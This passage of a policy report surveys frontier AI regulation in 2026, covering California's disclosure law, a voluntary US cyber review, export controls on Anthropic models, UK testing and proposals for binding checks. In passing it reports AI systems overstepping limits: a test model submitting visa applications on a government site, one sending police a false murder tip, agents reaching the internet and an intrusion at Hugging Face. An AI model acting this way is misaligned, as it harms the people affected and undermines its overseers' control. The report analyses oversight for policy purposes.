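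Kwon and Casper are much less confident about verification. California's law requires summaries of risk assessments but not the underlying test data, and they find no independent way to check whether a summary is accurate. If a company wrote that its model posed little risk in internal use, an official could ask for clarification but could not rerun the tests. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives, and with medicines, where companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

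The disagreement may depend on what California does next. A year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues were still advising the state on basic questions, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They also think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Without these, a state could not verify companies' claims. For now, the law requires companies to write down and publish what they do, which helps outsiders, but it does much more to make companies describe risks than to test those descriptions.

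The penalties are also small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the main duties and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. In Shavell's terms, a company weighing only the fine against the value of an early launch would have little reason to wait. Embarrassment and lawsuits may matter more, because a published framework gives customers, journalists and courts a standard to hold the company to.

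### A federal review that companies can refuse

The US government instead concentrated on hacking. In May 2026, President Trump was preparing an order that would have required a security review of frontier models. According to CPO Magazine, this draft had more compulsory elements and allowed up to 90 days for the review, but the White House dropped it at the last minute after technology executives lobbied against it.

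Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passes a set threshold.
2. Officials measure the model's ability with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects military networks, makes the decision after consulting other officials.
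3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary. The order also rules out using its provisions on AI models to create a mandatory system of licences, permits or advance clearance for new models.

In the official text, the 30 days come before limited release, though news reports have often described them as a review before public release. Limited release is earlier, which gives officials more time to act, but the review would still follow a good deal of internal use. A 30-day review before the limited release of Mythos Preview would have begun on 8 March 2026, when Anthropic's staff had already been using the model widely for 12 days. A developer can ask about a model while it is still under development,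 but is not required to.

Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 makes it much easier to justify. In the earlier calculation, when harm was permanent, a test that delayed release by 30 days had to catch at least 27% of dangers. A 90-day delay loses three times as much, so the review would have to catch at least 82%, and few tests are likely to be that good. A longer review would be easier to justify if it ran alongside the company's own tests and added little to the total delay.

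Keeping a benchmark classified prevents companies from training their models on its questions and avoids revealing to attackers which skills the government fears most. The order lets officials share assessments with developers where appropriate, so a company may still learn how its model did.

However, the review covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a biological virus, or that tended to evade its developer's control, would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. The order therefore covers the danger for which developers have the best evidence, but not the other three that they mainly test for.

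Other parts of the order address problems that appeared during Project Glasswing. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which are real and decide which to fix first. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, says the clearinghouse opened in July. Maintainers of open-source software already had more reports than they could handle, so a clearinghouse that removed duplicates and false alarms could help them more than another scanner would.

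### A threshold nobody outside can see

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the administration had not disclosed the tests or when companies would start using them. As of 10 September, the administration had still not published the framework, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

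Officials have good reasons to keep the questions in a hacking test secret, but the reasons for keeping the rules of the review secret are less clear. These rules include how a company enters the review, how long officials take to reply, and whether a developer can challenge a decision. Publishing them would tell an attacker very little. It would help smaller developers that have no regular contact with the White House and let outsiders judge whether officials had followed their own procedure.

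The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch a mistake. This slightly overstates the director's role, because the order gives the work on the benchmark and threshold to three departments, with the NSA acting for one of them. But the director still helps write the standard, makes the final decision, and consults only other administration officials.

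If the benchmark threshold is too high, a dangerous model goes unreviewed, and if it is too low, the government assigns its few skilled testers to models that add little to what attackers already have. An outside expert might notice either error by comparing the benchmark with other tests.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently. These centres already do secret work for the same agencies and don't depend on money from AI companies. Federal officials would still make the final decision. The centres are not completely independent of the government, since it funds them, but using them would bring in people who did not write the original test.

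It also recommends that the government publish criteria for trusted partners, a term the order does not define. Early access to a covered model helps a company repair its systems before its competitors can. Without criteria, a bank that is refused access can't tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked the right connections.

### Blocking a model without a licensing law

On 12 June, ten days after ruling out a licensing system, the administration took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market with an export control directive. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the directive's ban on foreign nationals included those inside the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees.

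The directive doesn't legally conflict with the order. The licensing clause limits only what officials can do under that section of the order, and a later clause preserves departments' existing powers, including export control. But export control is an odd tool for this purpose because it concerns who receives a technology, not whether the technology is safe. A developer able to check every customer's nationality could have kept the models available to Americans, including criminals.

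On 26 June, the government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom officials had approved. About 20 had approval at first (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on Anthropic's models on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

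Officials can act quickly when they believe a safeguard has failed. They responded to Fable 5 in three days, faster than a legislature could have, and reversed their decision within three weeks. The quick response would have mattered a great deal if Fable 5 had been as dangerous as they feared.

Critics doubt that the suspension was justified. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models. Anthropic also found that weaker models could write the same exploit code. If Stamos is right, the suspension prevented little harm and took away tools that defenders were using. The framework for reviews did not yet exist in June, so there was no agreed test to settle the question.

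Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to the procedure itself: "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI complied with the request but said government control of access should not become the long-term default. In July, sources told CNBC that the administration was now choosing which companies could use new frontier models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve releases by private companies.

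In practice, officials may only need to ask a developer to hold something back. A developer that has seen the government switch off a competitor's best models has an obvious reason to agree. Such requests give the public some protection, but nobody can predict what will trigger one, and there is no way to appeal. Three bills in Congress would give the government legal power to block models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

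### Promises with deadlines, and a demand for incident reports

Since September, the White House has also asked for checks that apply regardless of a model's hacking ability or whether it is being launched. On 29 September, Trump published an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. They centre on independent audits and strong internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

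The accord initially had no deadlines. In early December, the companies agreed to those listed by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

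An auditor with continuing access could examine internal use, which the 30-day review largely misses. But the companies have promised only to hire auditors by the deadline, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, then release several models before anyone outside the company had read an audit. Much of the audits' value also depends on whether auditors can publish findings that a company dislikes, which evaluators who rely on companies for access already find difficult.

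The administration has used stronger language about incidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filled in 20 visa applications on the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that officials had processed none of the applications and that the model had not broken into the department's systems. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder.

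The president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded on 9 October that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, a duty it called "not optional". But it named no penalty for companies that fail to disclose incidents, and Curi and colleagues found no explanation of how officials would enforce the duty.

Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. New York's 72-hour limit would have run out by 3 October at the latest, if the law had been in force and covered such an incident. The longer delay came before the discovery, when the application from May went unnoticed for about four months. No reporting deadline would have shortened that delay, because deadlines start when a company discovers a problem. Requiring companies to monitor their tests would have helped more than faster reporting.

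A new government task force may produce a better system. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that one of its leaders, Emil Michael, will build a channel for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

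### The UK tests models by agreement

The UK has no equivalent of the European duties or the American export directive. Its main instrument is the AI Security Institute, which began work in November 2023 and tests frontier models before release when companies let it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through these tests. They also stress that it has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could change this.

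Voluntary agreements have worked well for the institute because it has useful skills. Companies get free tests from national security experts, and the institute gets access to models that it has no legal right to see. It can also publish results that embarrass a developer, as it did with the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra. But a company can withdraw its cooperation at any time, and it turned out that the company's own government can end that cooperation too.

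On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the administration wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a sign of a softer attitude towards international safety work.

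The restriction lasted 17 days. The institute has sometimes had only a few days with a model before release, so a hold of that length could easily take up the whole testing period. If American agencies used their full 30 days first, a company would have to delay its launch for British tests or go ahead without them.

The stated reason has some force. If a model can find flaws in American government systems, each extra organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it. But unlike an ordinary customer, the institute tests the model and can find dangers that American agencies miss. Suppose losing its tests lowers the chance of catching a dangerous model by ten percentage points. With the invented figures for permanent harm, that adds 0.05 × 0.1 × 220 = 1.1 to the expected harm. To be worthwhile, the hold would have to prevent more harm than that through better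 security.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can't count on early access. They suggest that it also support British testing companies, for instance by helping to set the standard for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, and do more research on ways to verify what AI systems and companies are doing. This work would make the institute useful even if a company or foreign government withheld a model, but it could not replace the information gained from testing a frontier model before release.

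A legal right to test models would strengthen the institute's position but not guarantee it access. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but an American company under pressure from the US government might then delay its British launch. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Testing in the UK was still voluntary in November 2026, so the institute depended on those companies' goodwill.

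## Proposals for binding or earlier checks

American developers can still launch a model without official permission, but two of the largest have asked for stricter rules. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, and Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days later, with an essay by Amodei. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed checks that begin much earlier. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined another option, licensing AI models as governments license medicines.

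| Proposal | When the check falls | What a failure triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Before release, once a federal agency has the capacity | Published findings, but the developer still decides |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | At release and at least every six months | Fines, a ban on further releases, or limits on a released model |
| Amodei, November 2026 | At the start of training and of internal use, before a model helps to build the next one, and at release | A block on training or release |
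| Drug-style approval | Before sale | No licence, so no sale |

### Anthropic's power to block a release

Amodei had earlier preferred disclosure laws because he feared that detailed laws would target the wrong dangers, as parts of Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy had. A footnote in Anthropic's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that requirements of little value can take up 95% of a company's compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are not covered at all. A law is also much harder to change than a company's own policy.

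Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills changed Amodei's view, and politicians had also become more willing to act. In his essay, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. His main template for regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States.

Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This exempts small companies, but a start-up with revenue of $100 million and a research budget of $400 million could also publish the weights of a dangerous model without falling under the rules. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make more sense as training becomes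 cheaper.

Covered developers would test for the four main dangers, publish a risk report at least every six months and report critical incidents within 15 days. Unlike in California, theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. But loss of control would still count only if it caused death or injury, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might again go unreported.

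Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to start working regularly with an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. It could generally publish what it liked, except for confidential information. That would be a large change from METR's recent work, where Anthropic could edit the summaries before publication.

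Anthropic offers several options for enforcement. In the main one, a government agency could act in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required documents.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

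The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from releasing more models until it had corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. The third ground could matter a great deal, since outside testers have sometimes had only three working days for testing.

The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because the agency's review would come later. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency would review documents that a developer publishes when it releases a model or in its next risk report, so a dangerous model could already be on the market. The agency's power would be more like the power to ground an aircraft after a bad inspection. Using it would limit continuing harm but could come too late to prevent permanent harm from the first model that fails.

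### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI wants CAISI, the federal testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before release. These evaluations would become mandatory once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

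In a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that these conditions make a mandatory check nearly advisory. The check is weakest when CAISI is busiest, because a missed deadline results in automatic permission. Khan suggests a short extension instead.

In the earlier invented example with permanent harm, the test prevented an expected harm of 6.6, while the delay caused a loss of 3. If CAISI finishes only half its evaluations in time, the harm prevented falls to 3.3. If developers then act on only half of its warnings, it falls to 1.65, and the check is no longer worth the delay. Publishing the findings would put some pressure on developers to act. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, which would give companies that sell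 to the government another reason to cooperate.

OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan points out that Congress could replace state laws quickly, while CAISI would need years to develop tests, so the country could lose its existing rules before the new ones work. Anthropic would let federal law override state law only if the federal law was at least as strong as the framework, and only on the specific matters the federal law covered.

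Under OpenAI's proposal, certified assessors would periodically examine both the powerful models that companies use internally and the companies' progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. But the proposal's duty to report incidents covers "deployed models", which may exclude a research prototype like the one that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face a month after the proposal.

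### Moving the check into development

Amodei's November essay responds more directly to dangers that arise before release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers test models and can block both releases and internal training.
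3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above set levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The first three proposals would let outsiders observe a model throughout its development and use. An evaluator already inside OpenAI could have asked why its agents were reaching the internet in May 2026, two months before the break-in. The fourth and fifth proposals would also slow development. Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he prefers pauses in training because they reward developers for making their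 technology safer. A company can resume training earlier if it solves the safety problem quickly.

A law would require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. The table shows how many new generations a company could build in a year if it needs a given number of days of research with its newest model to build the next one and makes no progress during the wait.

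| Length of wait | If each generation takes 60 days of research | If each generation takes 10 days of research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 4.9 | 15.2 |
| 60 days | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 2.4 | 3.7 |

The wait matters most if AI makes research very fast. A 60-day wait halves the pace of development when each generation of models takes 60 days, but cuts it by about 86% when each takes ten. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait. A company might also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of them "significant" on its own.

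A 60-day wait also gives testers about 43 working days, more than twice the 20 that are appropriate for most tests under the European code. A 14-day wait gives them only ten working days, the same time METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1.

### What Anthropic has adopted

Anthropic has chosen a 14-day wait for itself, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between this and the proposed 60 to 90 days to commercial pressure, though Amodei has said the company may lengthen the wait.

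Such a limit may be needed soon. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a few weeks earlier Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. In April, Anthropic had judged that Mythos Preview fell short of that threshold.

Anthropic has taken several other steps towards the five principles. It has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture employee-like access. It has postponed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next generation of models from November until at least January, to improve their alignment and protect their weights. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it temporarily limited internal use of one model while testing continued. Constantin adds that more than 100 technical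 staff are moving to safety and security work.

These steps cover parts of the framework, but they give no outsider a veto. Parekh notes that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic could end the 14-day wait at any time, just as it dropped what many readers had taken as a promise to pause.

OpenAI moved toward a similar position on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want AI companies to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each step up in capability. In June, the company had not wanted even the government's evaluator to have the power to stop a release.

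### Whether drug-style approval fits

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out a minimum set of experiments and the government grants a licence based at least partly on the results. They identify several problems with applying it to frontier AI: the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms, the harms can spread from one place to another, and many organisations help to build and run a system.

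Recent models show that the first difficulty is real. A drug is a fixed substance, while Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model with different filters, and a customer can make either more capable by adding tools. A regulator would have to decide whether each variant needed its own licence. It would also have to work quickly. Amodei complains in his June essay that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory system, and a frontier model is out of date within months.

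Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and they expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI rules could overcome some of the problems. Testing for hacking skill has improved considerably since they wrote in 2024, so a licence limited to that danger would now be more workable. There is still no adequate test to support a licence that requires proof that a model would never escape control.

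### Capture and political misuse

Some objections would apply to a binding rule at any stage. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In June, Axios had predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Sceptics quoted by Scientific American saw the company's warnings as business strategy, partly because one call for a pause came days after it filed to sell shares to the public.

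This concern has some basis. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. The thresholds protect the smallest companies, but a growing company would have to pay the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders. Anthropic's shares also rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delays, according to Parekh, so investors did not seem to expect serious damage.

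The details of the November plan fit the accusation less well. A wait before using a much stronger model in research mainly slows the company that has the strongest model, and its competitors could use the time to catch up. Amodei also opposes weakening AI companies' liability and wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Neither position would help an established company avoid scrutiny.

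Regulatory capture is more likely to happen in the design of the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on its measures of self-improvement, using the developers' data. Khan warns that a neutral law based on "industry-authored benchmarks" would in effect let the industry regulate itself. Regulators need the companies' expertise, but they could publish their testing methods, have independent experts check those methods and make the final decision themselves. A law can include these protections whether the check happens before training or after release.

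A government could also use a power to block for political ends. It might hold up a company that had criticised the president while letting a friendlier competitor release a similar model. Anthropic proposes several limits to prevent this:

- The agency might have to persuade a court before imposing a remedy, with temporary measures for imminent dangers.
- It could act only on the listed violations and not on its own view of the risk.
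- It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal quickly.

Two days after Anthropic published these limits, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the stated reason as "undefined national security concerns". The government acted without an AI safety law, so refusing to pass one does not remove the danger of arbitrary decisions. A narrow law with a right of appeal could reduce that danger if it also stopped officials from using export controls for the same purpose.

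Because the limits stop the agency from using its own judgement, it couldn't act on a danger that the evaluator missed. The public would also find it harder to monitor a power over training than a power over release. Customers notice when a product disappears, but few people outside a company would know that officials had stopped a training run.

### Tests, evaluators and China

The remaining objections depend more on when a check happens. Anthropic accepts that evaluating frontier models is a young discipline, and Khan adds that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, the dangers that checks during development most need to catch. A rule that blocks a release because the model has proven hacking skill is therefore better supported than one that blocks training because a model might later escape control.

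Poor tests are a reason to choose carefully what happens when a model fails one. A false alarm does much less damage if it leads to further checks instead of a permanent ban. Anthropic's proposed ban on further releases would be temporary, ending once the developer had corrected the problem. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators can also start before the tests are good enough to justify a veto, and would help improve the tests.

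The shortage of evaluators is easier to estimate. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. If each produced a major new model every two months, there would be 30 a year. Testing each model for the four dangers, at 20 working days per danger, would take about ten full-time teams. Khan says a draft bill in the House implies funding for CAISI of about $100 million a year, or $10 million per team. Adding checks of the same length at the start of training and at the start of internal use would triple the work to 30 teams, leaving $3.3 million for each.

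Besides needing money, the government would have to hire from the companies it was checking, which pay far more. Khan suggests that because there are so few developers, government staff could do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private firms. Anthropic worries that if private firms do the assessments, companies will choose the most lenient evaluator. It proposes that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

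The objection about China is weakest against checks at release. A company that holds back a product can keep improving its technology in private, so the country's lead need not shrink. A pause in development could shrink it. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If Chinese developers kept their pace, one 60-day pause would use up about a third of a six-month lead, and three would use up nearly all of it.

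Chinese developers might slow down as well, since some of them learn from American models. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on chips. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That is plausible for one or two pauses, but a law that required a pause with every generation would need either an agreement with China or good evidence that the United States was keeping its lead.

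### The criticism that the proposals are too weak

Other critics think these proposals require too little. Mowshowitz shares Amodei's views on liability and state laws, but calls the safety standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "still woefully inadequate". By competing to build the most powerful models, the company also pushes its rivals to go faster. If its standard is too low, the world would still be dangerous even if every developer copied Anthropic. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the November announcement came as criticism grew from safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies.

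In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to who is making the decisions. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf thinks people should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop trusting Anthropic with so much power. This criticism applies more strongly to the voluntary steps than to the proposed law, which would give some of that power to the government.

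Amodei rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The June essay said that the most powerful systems might one day need rules more like those for nuclear material than those for aircraft, but advised against adopting rules before the evidence supported them. Less than six months later, Amodei proposed a power to block training. If Congress took two years to pass either version, the tasks that AI can complete would become about a hundred times longer at the rate METR measured, so a law with fixed thresholds could be out of date before it took effect.
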